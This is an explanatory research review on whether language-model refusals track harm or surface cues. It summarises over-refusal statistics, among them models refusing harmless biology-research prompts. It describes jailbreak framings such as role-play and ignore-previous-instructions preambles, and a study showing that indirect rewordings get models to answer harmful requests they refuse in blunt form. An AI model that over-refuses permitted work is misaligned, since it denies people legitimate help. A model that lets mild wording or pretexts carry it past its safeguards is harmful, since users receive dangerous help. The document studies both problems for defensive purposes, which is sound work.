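# Telling harm reasoning from attack-pattern detection in language-model refusals

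## The question and the prompts that can answer it

Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude sometimes decline to help with a request, which researchers call a refusal. Refusals come mostly from safety training, in which developers teach a model which requests to turn down. A model may refuse because it has worked out, from what the user wants and what would follow, that helping would do harm. It may also refuse because the prompt resembles those it learned to refuse in training. For example, the prompt may contain the word "kill" or open with the kind of role-play frame that people use to get around safeguards.

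Harm reasoning and attack-pattern detection predict the same reply to most prompts, so watching a model refuse dangerous requests doesn't show which one explains the refusals. The difference matters in use because a model that reacts to a prompt's resemblance to an attack will refuse to help a programmer kill a frozen process, and it may help with something dangerous when the wording is mild.

### How training ties refusals to wording

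Developers first train a network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. The resulting base model does not refuse much. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) followed Olmo 3 7B, an open model with seven billion adjustable parameters, through its training stages. On SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, the share of unsafe answers fell from 39.0% for the base model to 3.0% after the first round of instruction training, and was 3.9% at the end of training.

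That first round is supervised fine-tuning. Developers pair harmful prompts with written refusals and harmless prompts with helpful answers, then adjust the network to make those replies more probable. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the objective as a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \sum l(x_h, y_r) + (1-\alpha) \sum l(x_b, y_a)$$

Here $x_h$ is a harmful prompt and $y_r$ its refusal, $x_b$ is a harmless ("benign") prompt and $y_a$ its answer, and $l$ is a penalty that grows as the model gives the wanted reply less probability. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the refusals count relative to the helpful answers. The formula doesn't mark which part of $x_h$ made it harmful. Xue and colleagues give the example of a user who wants help with a fake testimonial video. The request contains the harmless phrases "create a video" and "Can you help me",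 and training links them to refusal along with the deceit, so even harmless wording can become a cue for refusal.

Reinforcement learning often comes next. The model writes its own replies, and a scoring system rewards the good ones. In *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025) argue that both methods provide superficial supervision, because the label or reward attaches to the prompt and the final decision, never to the consequences that make the decision right.

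This is less true of models that reason in writing before they reply. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained its o1 and o3 models. Developers put the safety policy in front of each prompt, recorded the model's reasoning, and then trained on that reasoning with the policy text removed. Even so, o3 fully answered one phrasing of a technical question and flatly refused another that asked for the same information. This may not have been a mistake about harm, because OpenAI's policy at the time depended on the user's intent, and phrasing is evidence of intent, though weak. For GPT-5, the company moved to a reward that multiplies a reply's helpfulness by its safety, which shifts the focus of training from the prompt to the output.

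### Cues, shortcuts and two senses of knowing that something is harmful

A surface cue is a feature of wording or format that often accompanies harmful prompts but does not make a request harmful. The two kinds that matter most here are alarming words and attack signatures. Wu and colleagues give an example of an alarming word, the "kill" in a user's question about how to kill a Python process. Attack signatures are cues in a prompt's form, such as the role-play preambles, hypothetical framings and persona instructions listed in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), any of which can surround an innocent request. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds orders to ignore earlier instructions, which dominate the data for training models against prompt injection (commands that an attacker slips into the text a model reads).

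The two kinds of cue need separate tests, because a model can be sensitive to one and not the other. Prompt length can also be a cue. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that the plain harmful prompts in HarmBench, a standard benchmark, average about 18 tokens, while attack-styled prompts in WildJailbreak, another collection, average 142 when harmful and 191 when harmless. Comparing plain with attack-styled prompts therefore also means comparing short prompts with long ones. This is why it is better to use matched pairs, in which two prompts differ in one chosen respect and are otherwise as alike as possible.

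If a model learns a rule based on a cue, it has learned a shortcut, which works on the training data but fails when the cue or the harm is present without the other.

The alternative to a shortcut could be either harm recognition or harm reasoning. Harm recognition means that the model holds information separating harmful from harmless requests by what they ask for. Harm reasoning means that the model judges whether a request is harmful from its content, intent and likely consequences. A model can recognise harm without reasoning about it. If it has learned that forged documents are off limits, it will recognise a request for one without considering who would suffer from it. But suppose a user asks how to reset the password of an email account, having mentioned three sentences earlier that the account belongs to a former partner. No single phrase is objectionable, so the model has to put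 the two facts together to see the harm. Evidence that refusals follow harm rather than wording is therefore evidence of recognition, but only sometimes of reasoning.

### Four kinds of prompt, four rules

A request can be harmful or harmless, and the prompt can include a cue or leave it out, which gives four kinds of prompt. The table shows what a model would do with each kind under each of four simple rules. In the table, the cue is a role-play frame, the harmful request is for a forged doctor's note, and the harmless request is for a soup recipe.

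| Prompt | Refuse on harm | Refuse on the cue | Refuse on either | Refuse only on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with cue (forged note, in a role-play frame) | refuses | refuses | refuses | refuses |
| Harmful, no cue (forged note, asked for plainly) | refuses | answers | refuses | answers |
| Harmless, with cue (soup recipe, in the same frame) | answers | refuses | refuses | answers |
| Harmless, no cue (soup recipe, asked for plainly) | answers | answers | answers | answers |

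Only the two middle rows, where harm and cue disagree, can tell the rules apart. Wu and colleagues built a benchmark of 600 requests that crosses harm and cue in a similar way, and they name the two errors that can occur in these rows. One is an unsafe answer to a harmful request in innocent language, which they count as a jailbreak. The other is over-refusal, the refusal of a harmless request.

Real models often refuse some of the prompts in a row and answer the rest. Suppose a model refuses 95% of prompts in the first row, 70% in the second, 30% in the third and 1% in the last. Harm then raises the refusal rate by 65 percentage points when the cue is present and by 69 when it is absent, while the cue raises it by 25 points when the request is harmful and by 29 when it is not. Both affect refusals, but harm has the larger effect. For any given model, the question is usually how much each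 one matters.

The table has two limitations. First, people invented attack signatures to suppress refusals, so a model may refuse the plain request for a forged note but write the note inside the role-play frame. None of the four rules predicts this pattern. In the safety tests of *Olmo 3* (2025), Qwen 3 32B scored 67.3 out of 100 on HarmBench but refused only 12.6% of harmful prompts in attack style. Second, the table can only show whether a model relies on the cue that the experimenter crossed with harm. A model that refuses the plain request for a forged note does not need the role-play frame to refuse, but it may still be reacting to the word "forged".

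### An invented training set

If a developer fine-tunes a model on 1,000 harmful prompts that all carry an attack signature and 1,000 harmless prompts that carry none, all four rules classify every prompt correctly, because both middle rows of the table are empty. If the developer then adds 50 harmless prompts that carry a signature, the signature rule gets those 50 wrong and the other 2,000 right, for a score of 97.6%. On a test with 100 prompts of each of the four kinds, the same rule would score 50%.

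| Prompts | Harm | Cue | Either | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 harmful with signature, 1,000 harmless without | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, plus 50 harmless with signature | 100% | 97.6% | 97.6% | 100% |
| 100 of each of the four kinds | 100% | 50% | 75% | 75% |

Even the balanced test's results need to be read row by row, because the "either" and "both" rules tie at 75% while making opposite mistakes. The 50 extra prompts don't help detect the "both" rule, because only harmful prompts without a signature would expose it.

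The usual training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the wanted reply, so it is large for confident mistakes. A model that looks only at the signature therefore minimises its penalty by refusing prompts with a signature about 95% of the time (1,000 in 1,050) and answering all the rest. This achieves about 86% of the reduction in penalty that the harm rule achieves, relative to a model that ignores the prompt. The remaining 14% is a real incentive to learn about harm, but a large network can also achieve that reduction by memorising the 50 exceptions.

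Li and colleagues offer a formal condition for shortcuts of this sort. Write $\phi(x)$ for a surface feature of the prompt $x$ and $z$ for its label, benign or attack. A shortcut becomes attractive, they argue, when

$$I(\phi(x); z) \gg I(\text{semantic intent}(x); z),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity tells about another. Taken literally this asks for too much. If the labels follow intent exactly, then intent carries all the information about the label that there is, and no cue can carry more. In the invented data the signature carries 0.86 bits and harm 1.00. A shortcut needs only a cue that is nearly as informative as intent and easier to compute, which is closer to what Li and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper, where they blame easily detectable cues and the lack of harmless examples that resemble attacks.

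Empty cells occur in real training data. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) audited two datasets used to train guard models, the separate classifiers that label prompts or replies as safe or unsafe. Among replies to harmful prompts, refusal phrases appeared almost exclusively in those labeled "unharmful", and adding such a phrase to a harmful reply could flip a guard model's verdict. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the safety reinforcement learning of Qwen3-4B used prompts only from the harmful half of WildJailbreak. Xue and colleagues point out that developers often do add harmless prompts, but take them from general collections of everyday instructions, which fill the bottom row of the table and leave the third row nearly empty.

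WildJailbreak is the main public attempt to cover all four kinds of prompt. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which introduced the dataset, reports 50,050 plain harmful prompts, 50,050 plain harmless ones, 82,728 harmful ones in attack style and 78,706 harmless ones in attack style. The plain harmless prompts are designed to share keywords or topics with unsafe ones, so a "plain" prompt has no attack signatures but may still contain alarming words.

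### Why a high refusal rate does not settle it

A standard harmful-prompt benchmark contains only harmful prompts, and most are obviously harmful from their wording. *Intent Laundering* (2026) counted the most common words and phrases in HarmBench and AdvBench, two of the most widely used benchmarks, and found that overtly alarming language was heavily overrepresented. For alarming words, such a benchmark therefore samples mainly the top row of the table, where all four rules refuse. A model that refused every prompt would also get a perfect score.

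*Olmo 3* reports that K2-V2 70B Instruct scored 99.7 on HarmBench and refused 99.6% of WildJailbreak's harmful attack-styled prompts, but answered only 5.7% of the harmless attack-styled ones. On XSTest, however, which mixes 200 unsafe prompts with 250 safe ones that borrow their form or vocabulary, it scored 87.9. If that score is the plain share of correct decisions, the model made about 54 errors, so it answered at least 78% of the safe prompts even if every error was a refusal of one. These results roughly match the "refuse on either" column for attack signatures, but with much more tolerance of alarming words. A reader could not infer this pattern from the HarmBench score alone.

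Comparisons between successive models have the same problem. Anthropic reports that on cybersecurity cases in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refuses more. Sharper judgement of harm could explain the more reliable refusals, but so could a greater readiness to refuse anything about hacking, and the increase in over-refusal makes this second explanation plausible. A low over-refusal rate, such as Anthropic reports for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in general policy areas, is evidence for the harm rule only to the extent that the harmless test prompts contained the cues.

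### Looking inside the network

A model's activations are evidence, as well as its replies. When a network processes a prompt, it turns each token into a list of numbers, called activations, and passes the lists through a stack of layers that each update them. Olmo 3 7B has 32 layers and 4,096 activations per token at each layer, so a 20-token question produces about 2.6 million activations.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from a model's activations, usually by taking a weighted sum of them. Researchers often train one probe per layer to see where a property becomes readable. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports probes for the language of the text in a multilingual model. They were right 99.6% of the time at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% by layer 18, compared with 17% for guessing. The user's language is therefore much less readable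 in the middle of that network than in these early and late layers.

The usual score for a harm probe is the AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one. Suppose two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.6 and two harmless ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because the AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, researchers who compare detectors for practical use often match their false-alarm rates instead. They set each detector to flag the same share of harmless prompts, say 5%, and count how many harmful ones it catches.

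A direction is a line in activation space along which a property increases. The simplest way to find one is to subtract the average activations for one set of prompts from the average for another. Suppose a toy network has two activations, which average (1, 1) on plain harmless prompts and (3, 1) on plain harmful ones. The harm direction is the difference, (2, 0), and a new prompt's position along it, called its projection, shows how harmful the prompt looks by this measure. Refusal can also have a direction. *Mood Matters* (2026) describes earlier work by Arditi and colleagues in which the projection onto a single direction determined whether a model refused or complied.

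In steering, researchers add a direction to the activations while the model runs and observe what changes. Adding (2, 0) to a harmless prompt at (1, 1) moves it to (3, 1), where the harmful prompts are. If the toy network then refuses a request for a soup recipe, the direction affects behaviour. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) steered with a harm direction and flipped the judgements in 33% of replies from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 23% from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Researchers can also delete the component of the activations along a direction to test whether the behaviour depends on that component.

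A probe can show that information is present in a model, but only an intervention of this kind can show that the model uses it. Information can easily be present without being used. *Mood Matters*, for example, found that a model's internal representation of harmful intent stayed stable when the grammatical form of a request changed, while its refusals did not. Steering also has a weakness. A large enough push can move activations where no real prompt would, so a change in behaviour under steering shows what the network can respond to, but not necessarily what it ordinarily responds to.

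The empty cells are a problem for both methods. A probe that detects only the attack signature would have an AUROC for harm of 1 on the invented training set's original 2,000 prompts, but 0.5 on the balanced test. Directions can also confuse harm with the signature. If a signature adds 3 to the toy network's second activation, harmful prompts with a signature average (3, 4). Subtracting the plain harmless average of (1, 1) gives (2, 3), which combines harm and signature. Steering with that direction might well produce refusals, but nobody could tell which of the two caused them. Subtracting the average of harmless prompts that carry the signature, (1, 4), gives (2, 0) again.

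## Crossing harm with alarming words

Two studies that varied harm and alarming wording separately reached nearly opposite conclusions. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, concluded that refusals depend mainly on harm and secondarily on wording. Wu and colleagues concluded that models rely too much on surface form and neglect consequences. Kwon's harmless but alarming prompts came from XSTest, which many later studies also use.

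### XSTest and its pairs

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts for *XSTest*, 25 in each of ten types, all single-sentence questions in English. They then edited safe prompts slightly to make them clearly unsafe, for example by changing killing a Python process to killing a person. This produced only 200 unsafe prompts because, in the discrimination and privacy types, each unsafe prompt serves as the contrast for two safe ones.

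Many of these pairs use the same alarming word in a safe prompt and an unsafe one, so a model that refuses because of the word will refuse both. Without the unsafe prompts, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

Röttger and colleagues read every reply and classified it as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, in which the model both declines and answers. The table shows the share of safe prompts that two of the models they tested fully refused.

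| Type of safe prompt | Example | Llama 2 70B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homonyms | buying a can of coke | 28% | 0% |
| Figurative language | making someone explode with laughter | 12% | 0% |
| Safe targets | gutting a fish | 40% | 0% |
| Safe contexts | building a weapon in Minecraft | 96% | 0% |
| Definitions | what LSD is | 40% | 4% |
| Real discrimination, nonsense group | why white grapes should not have kids | 60% | 0% |
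| Nonsense discrimination, real group | why a minority cannot time-travel | 16% | 0% |
| Historical events | the Trail of Tears | 32% | 0% |
| Privacy, public figures | a queen's date of birth | 12% | 8% |
| Privacy, fictional characters | James Bond's social security number | 44% | 52% |
| All 250 | | 38% | 6.4% |

Llama 2 partially refused another 21.6% of the safe prompts when run with its original system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. Without that prompt, full refusals fell to 14%. Mistral 7B Instruct fully refused under 1% of the safe prompts, but it also complied with even the most unsafe ones.

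Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals to "lexical overfitting", or oversensitivity to certain words or phrases. Llama 2's partial refusals suggest that a model can overreact to a word even when it interprets the question correctly. When asked for good ways of killing time at an airport, Llama 2 declined to promote harmful activities and then listed ways to pass the time. The explanation fits GPT-4's refusals less well, because nearly all of them concerned private details of fictional characters, and the likely trigger was the kind of information requested rather than a violent word. XSTest therefore tests sensitivity to topics as well as to alarming words.

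Newer models rarely fail XSTest. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists scores from 0.95 for DeepSeek R1 to 0.99 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.96 and GPT-5 at 0.97. Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* page, which draws on replies from 81 models to all 450 prompts, marks the test as saturated, meaning it no longer separates good models. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) screened six production models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused only 0.4–2.8% of the safe prompts.

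The same six models refused 15.2–45.2% of the prompts in FalseReject, a newer over-refusal benchmark. *RefusalBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of harmless biology-research prompts, up from 32.9% for an earlier Opus release. Current models have mostly stopped refusing short everyday questions for containing a word like "kill", but they still over-refuse other kinds of prompts. XSTest has been public since 2023, so developers have had time to train on similar prompts.

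### Kwon's two-by-two

Kwon pre-registered the experiment, fixing the word list, the groups of prompts and the decision thresholds before seeing any outcome. The list covers eight categories of alarming words, including violence, drugs and fraud. Each of the four cells holds 120 prompts from public collections. The harmful prompts come from AdvBench, and the plain harmless ones come from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The experiment tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters.

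| Cell | Source | Refusal rate | Mean harm-probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming | AdvBench prompts with a listed word | 100% | 0.983 |
| Harmful, no alarming word | AdvBench prompts without one | 100% | 0.982 |
| Harmless, alarming | XSTest safe prompts | 59% | 0.225 |
| Harmless, plain | Alpaca | 8% | 0.035 |

Kwon's conclusion rests mainly on the top two rows. The prompts in both rows come from AdvBench, so source and style are roughly constant, and the model refused every prompt whether or not it contained a listed word.

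Kwon also summarised the four cells with a logistic regression, which treats the logarithm of the odds of refusal as a sum:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + 5.12\,H + 2.20\,W$$

Here $p$ is the probability of refusal, $H$ is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 otherwise, $W$ is 1 for an alarmingly worded prompt and 0 otherwise, and $\beta_0$ sets the baseline. Raising $e$ to the coefficients of $H$ and $W$ gives their estimated effects on the odds of refusal. Harm multiplies the odds by about 167, and alarming wording by about 9.

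The cells at 100% make both figures unreliable. Odds are $p/(1-p)$, which is infinite when a model refuses everything, so the fit to the two harmful cells keeps improving as the harm coefficient grows. A finite estimate has to come from something other than the data, usually a penalty on large coefficients. Applying the default penalty in scikit-learn, the software library Kwon used, to these four cells gives coefficients of roughly 5.1 and 2.2. The factor of 167 therefore probably reflects the penalty more than the model. The penalty would also have shrunk the wording effect. In the harmless cells, the odds of refusal are 0.59/0.41, or 1.44, for alarming prompts and 0.08/0.92, or 0.087, for plain ones, a ratio of about 17 rather than 9.

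A cell at 100% can also hide an effect of wording, because alarming words can't raise the refusal rate any further. Kwon therefore repeated the experiment on SmolLM2-1.7B, which refuses less readily. It refused 66% of the harmful prompts with a listed word, 59% of the harmful prompts without one, and 12% of the harmless prompts with alarming words. The coefficients were 2.83 for harm and 0.55 for wording, which multiply the odds of refusal by about 17 and 1.7.

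This is better evidence for Kwon's view than the Qwen result, because harmful prompts without alarming words drew far more refusals than harmless prompts with them, and neither rate was near its limit. Kwon describes the seven-point difference between the harmful cells as a real but small effect of wording. But with 120 prompts per cell, the margin of error on that difference is about 12 points, so the true effect could be zero, or more than twice as large as the one observed.

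### What the two-by-two leaves open

The harmful prompts without listed words are different AdvBench prompts, not rewrites of the ones with listed words, and they are still blunt. One is a request for how to commit insider trading, a phrase that signals a crime as plainly as any word on the list. The comparison shows that Qwen2.5-1.5B doesn't need the listed words to refuse, but not what it uses instead. A rule such as "refuse anything phrased like AdvBench" would also produce 100% refusal in both cells.

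Kwon acknowledges a similar problem in the harmless cells. All the alarming prompts come from XSTest and all the plain ones from Alpaca, so the gap between 59% and 8% combines the effect of wording with every other difference between the two collections. Kwon therefore treats the gap as an upper bound on the effect of wording. "Alarming" is also defined differently for harmless prompts. Only 54 of them contained a word from the list, too few to fill a cell, so Kwon decided in advance to use XSTest's safe prompts whether or not they contained one.

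The 59% also depends on how Kwon counted refusals, which was by searching each reply for phrases from a fixed list. This method may count a reply that declines and then answers as a refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, used language models as judges instead and reported over-refusal rates on XSTest of 0.44% for Qwen2.5-7B and 4.22% for Llama-3-8B. They seem to have divided by all 450 prompts, since all their XSTest rates are multiples of 1/450. If so, the rates among the 250 safe prompts are 0.8% and 7.6%, still far below 59%.

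Qwen2.5-7B is nearly five times the size of Kwon's model, which could explain some of the gap. But when Wu and colleagues also ran the 7B model on XSTest, with a judge from SORRY-Bench, it fulfilled only 65.6% of requests. Since both teams tested the same model, most of the difference between their results must come from the scoring or the set-up.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) defends phrase matching on XSTest because earlier work validated it against human annotation and it is easy to reproduce. The paper also notes that a classifier for harmful content would label a needless refusal "safe". That is a good argument against harm classifiers, but it doesn't apply to a judge that decides whether a reply is a refusal. Jordan found that phrase matching both missed refusals and counted other replies as refusals. By contrast, Al Hasan and Biswas used two judges from different model families,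 and the over-refusal rates the judges measured correlated at 0.99. The 59% is therefore reasonable evidence that this small model over-refuses alarming prompts, but a poor estimate of how often it does.

### The check on the harm probe

Kwon trained the harm probe to separate AdvBench prompts from Alpaca prompts using the activations at the last token. The probe's AUROC was 0.996, but a probe could achieve that by detecting violent vocabulary. XSTest is a harder test because its safe and unsafe prompts share much of their vocabulary. The probe's AUROC on XSTest was 0.79. It gave the safe prompts a mean score of 0.21, with 12% above the 0.5 threshold, and the unsafe prompts a mean of 0.49.

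So the probe detects more than alarming words, though the fall from 0.996 to 0.79 suggests that some of its original accuracy came from differences between AdvBench and Alpaca unrelated to harm. Kwon tried to fix this by adding a second source of harmful prompts to the training data. The mean score for unsafe XSTest prompts rose to 0.89, but false alarms on the safe ones rose from 12% to 64%, and the AUROC was 0.78. The new probe scored safe and unsafe prompts alike higher, but separated them no better.

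Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 59% of the harmless alarming prompts, while the probe put only about 12% of XSTest's safe prompts above its threshold. The model must therefore have refused many prompts that the probe scored as harmless. The information this probe measures probably did not cause those refusals.

Over-refusals of this kind misled Kwon at first. An earlier analysis, based on XSTest alone, measured the cosine between the directions for harm and refusal, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. The cosine was only about 0.1 in the deeper layers, so Kwon inferred that refusal depends on a feature separate from harm. Kwon later withdrew this conclusion. Most mismatches between harm and refusal on XSTest are over-refusals, so the refusal direction had partly picked up alarming wording. In the two-by-two, the refusal direction was closer to harm than to wording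 in the middle layers, but not very close to either: its cosine was 0.34 with harm and 0.13 with wording.

### The Consequence-Blindness Benchmark

Each request in CB-Bench, Wu and colleagues' benchmark, has a question and a background sentence that gives the user's situation and purpose. The background carries what they call semantic risk, and the question carries outcome risk. The table shows the four scenarios with an invented example.

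| Scenario | Background | Question | Right reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | The user wants to deceive an employer | How to forge a doctor's note | refuse |
| Q2 | The user trains staff to spot forgeries | How to forge a doctor's note | refuse |
| Q3 | The user trains staff to spot forgeries | What penalties forgers face | answer |
| Q4 | The user has already deceived an employer | What penalties forgers face | answer |

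Q1 and Q2 contain the same question word for word, as do Q3 and Q4. Wu and colleagues generated the requests with GPT-4o and filtered them by hand, keeping ten groups of four for each of 15 topics in areas such as finance and biotechnology.

Their two error rates use these pairs to measure how often a change of background alone reverses the model's decision. The jailbreak rate is the share of harmful questions refused in Q1 that the model answers in Q2. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless questions answered in Q3 that the model refuses in Q4. A combined CB-Score weights the first rate by the harmfulness of the replies and the second by a helpfulness rating, then averages the two on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better.

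| Model | Jailbreak rate | Over-refusal rate | CB-Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.8% | 46.2% | 0.26 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.2% | 48.8% | 0.25 |
| Llama-3-8B | 17.9% | 64.6% | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 18.1% | 57.5% | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 20.3% | 38.2% | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.0% | 42.7% | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 57.1% | 26.7% | 0.30 |
| QwQ-32B | 65.4% | 9.3% | 0.28 |
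| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 67.6% | 9.3% | 0.31 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 68.6% | 18.5% | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 78.3% | 5.3% | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 83.8% | 8.7% | 0.35 |

The models fall into two groups of six, which the CB-Score obscures. The first six usually keep refusing a harmful question when the background becomes innocent, but they also refuse many harmless questions when the background is suspicious. This is close to the "refuse on either" rule. The other six answer most harmful questions once the background is innocent and rarely refuse a harmless one, which is closer to "refuse only on both". GPT-4o, the main judge, agreed with human annotators about refusal on 79 of 100 sampled replies, so scoring errors could account for differences of a few points, but they are unlikely to explain the split, given the gap between 22% and 57%.

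A model that responded only to the outcome would score zero on both rates, and one that responded only to the background would score 100% on both. No model comes near either extreme. Wu and colleagues are right that the background influences every model they tested, but the results don't show that models ignore consequences. A model that adds up how suspicious the background and the question look, and refuses when the total passes a threshold, would make the same errors. It would fall in the first group if the threshold were low and in the second if it were high.

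Wu and colleagues also report that models trained to reason in writing do worse, mainly because they over-refuse more. The Thinking version of Qwen3-30B-A3B over-refuses more than the Instruct version, but QwQ and the three DeepSeek models, which also reason in writing, have the lowest over-refusal rates in the table. Reasoning before replying evidently doesn't guarantee that a model weighs outcomes well or consistently push its errors in one direction.

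Calling the background a surface cue is also problematic, because a stated plan to deceive an employer is evidence of what the user wants, while an alarming word such as "kill" in a computing question is not. Intent affects the likely consequences of an answer, so a model that considers it may be reasoning about harm, even if it is too trusting. The mistake in Q2 could be believing an unverified claim about the user's job, or overlooking that forgery instructions are equally useful to anyone who reads them. Q4 is stronger evidence of over-reliance on the background, because information about legal penalties does little harm even when given to a confessed forger.

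Wu and colleagues also trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B using only the scenarios where background and outcome agree (Q1 and Q3), then tested it on those where they conflict. In the middle layers, the probe identified the outcome risk almost perfectly. They conclude that the model encodes the distinction but does not consistently act on it, which is similar to what Kwon found by probing over-refused prompts. However, they generated the benchmark with instructions that harmless questions should typically concern laws, ethics or consequences, while harmful ones should ask for actionable information. The probe may therefore have learned to distinguish questions about penalties from questions about methods. A later section covers their separate experiment, in which they trained models on examples of reasoning about consequences.

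### Whether the two studies conflict

The two results are compatible because removing a sign of danger is a weaker intervention than adding a sign of safety. When Kwon's AdvBench prompts lack a listed word, the crime is still obvious and nothing suggests an innocent purpose. In Q2, the user gives a reason to believe the request is legitimate.

A made-up scoring rule shows how one model could produce both results. Suppose the model adds 4 points for a harmful question, 1 for an alarming word and 3 for a malicious background, subtracts 3 for an innocent background, and refuses if the total exceeds 2.

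| Request | Points | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful question with an alarming word | 5 | refuses |
| Harmful question without one | 4 | refuses |
| Harmful question, innocent background | 1 | answers |
| Harmless question with an alarming word | 1 | answers |
| Harmless question, malicious background | 3 | refuses |

Harm counts for more than any other feature under this rule, as Kwon would predict, but the model still makes both errors that Wu and colleagues describe. Real models don't fit the rule this neatly. Kwon's Qwen model, for instance, also refused many harmless prompts that merely sounded alarming.

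The studies tested different models, but both included the Qwen2.5 family. The 1.5B version refused all 120 of Kwon's harmful prompts that lacked a listed word. In CB-Bench, when the background was changed to an innocent one, the 7B version answered 60.6% of the harmful questions it had previously refused. The models differ in size, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it fits the idea that a reassuring context prevents refusal much more than the absence of alarming words does.

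Kwon's claim is best supported in a narrow form, that two small models refuse bluntly harmful requests mainly for reasons other than the listed words. Wu and colleagues provide evidence that a sentence about the user's purpose can often reverse a decision about the same question. Neither study tested whether a model would still refuse the same harmful request if it were put in milder language with no cover story.

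## The same harmful request in blunt and mild wording

To see whether mild language changes a model's decision, researchers have to give it the same harmful request in several wordings. Karne (2026) did this with 647 requests in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*. Karne also tested safety monitors, which check requests separately from the model's own refusals and flag those the model should not answer.

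### Three versions of each request

The requests come from three public collections of harmful prompts: 193 from Aegis 2.0, 168 from HarmBench and 286 from StrongREJECT. Claude Opus 5 assigned each request to one of three levels based on how openly it stated its aim. Each request kept its exact original wording at that level, and Claude wrote versions for the other two. The table shows the rules, with an invented request as an example.

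| Level | Rule for the wording | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | Implies the aim, if need be through a hypothetical, a story or a pretext | How a character in a story might get a day off with a home-made doctor's note |
| Direct | Names the act in neutral words, with no stated malice | How to make a fake doctor's note |
| Blunt | Names the act and adds the malice, the victim or the illegality | How to forge a doctor's note, cheat an employer and get away with it |

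Two judges, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, compared each new version with the original. They accepted it only if a full answer to either version would also satisfy the other, and if their average rating of explicitness rose by at least two points out of ten at each level. Of the 647 requests, 242 needed more than one attempt. Karne dropped another 67 requests, including 29 that Claude refused to rewrite, mostly about biology, so the results don't cover some of the most sensitive topics.

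Two people then checked 100 sets of three versions in shuffled order. They judged that all three versions made the same request in 97% and 100% of sets, and they picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83%. They matched the intended order of all three in only 38% and 33% of sets, compared with 17% expected from guessing, mostly because they often ranked the direct version as more explicit than the blunt one. The comparison between indirect wording and the other two is therefore more reliable than the comparison between direct and blunt wording.

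### How refusal changed

Karne ran the test mainly on Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model with 31 billion parameters, and repeated it on Qwen3-32B. Each model replied eight times to every version. The table shows how many of the 647 requests each model answered, counting a request as answered if at least one of the eight replies was helpful.

| Model | Indirect | Direct | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 340 (53%) | 71 (11%) | 12 (2%) |
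| Qwen3-32B | 482 (74%) | 114 (18%) | 27 (4%) |

Gemma refused 344 requests all eight times in blunt form and answered them in a milder one. For Qwen3-32B the number was 470.

These numbers are large because a request counted as answered if the model helped in at least one of eight tries. A model that helped at random 10% of the time would count as having answered 57% of requests, since $1 - 0.9^8 = 0.57$. So Gemma did not necessarily help with those 340 requests most of the time. The judge that labelled the replies erred toward undercounting help, because it labelled as evasive many replies that human annotators counted as help.

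Most of the change came between the direct and indirect versions. Gemma answered 12 requests in blunt form, 71 in direct form, which drops the stated malice, and 340 in indirect form, which implies the aim instead of stating it. It refused 344 requests in blunt form but answered them in a milder one, and it refused 284 of these in direct form too.

Gemma never helped with 89% of the direct requests, which name the harmful act in neutral words. This agrees with Kwon's finding that much smaller models refuse openly harmful requests even without alarming words.

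### Why monitors miss what the model answers

A monitor adds protection only on requests the model would otherwise answer. Karne tested seven monitors. Four were guard models, including gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons about a written policy before giving its verdict. The others were two probes on Gemma's activations and Latent Guard, which compares a prompt's activations with those of known harmful and harmless prompts. Each monitor's threshold was set to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary prompts. The table shows the results for indirect wording, except in the last column, which includes any wording level at which Gemma answered.

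| Monitor | Flagged, of requests Gemma refused | Flagged, of requests Gemma answered | Ratio | Missed, of the 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
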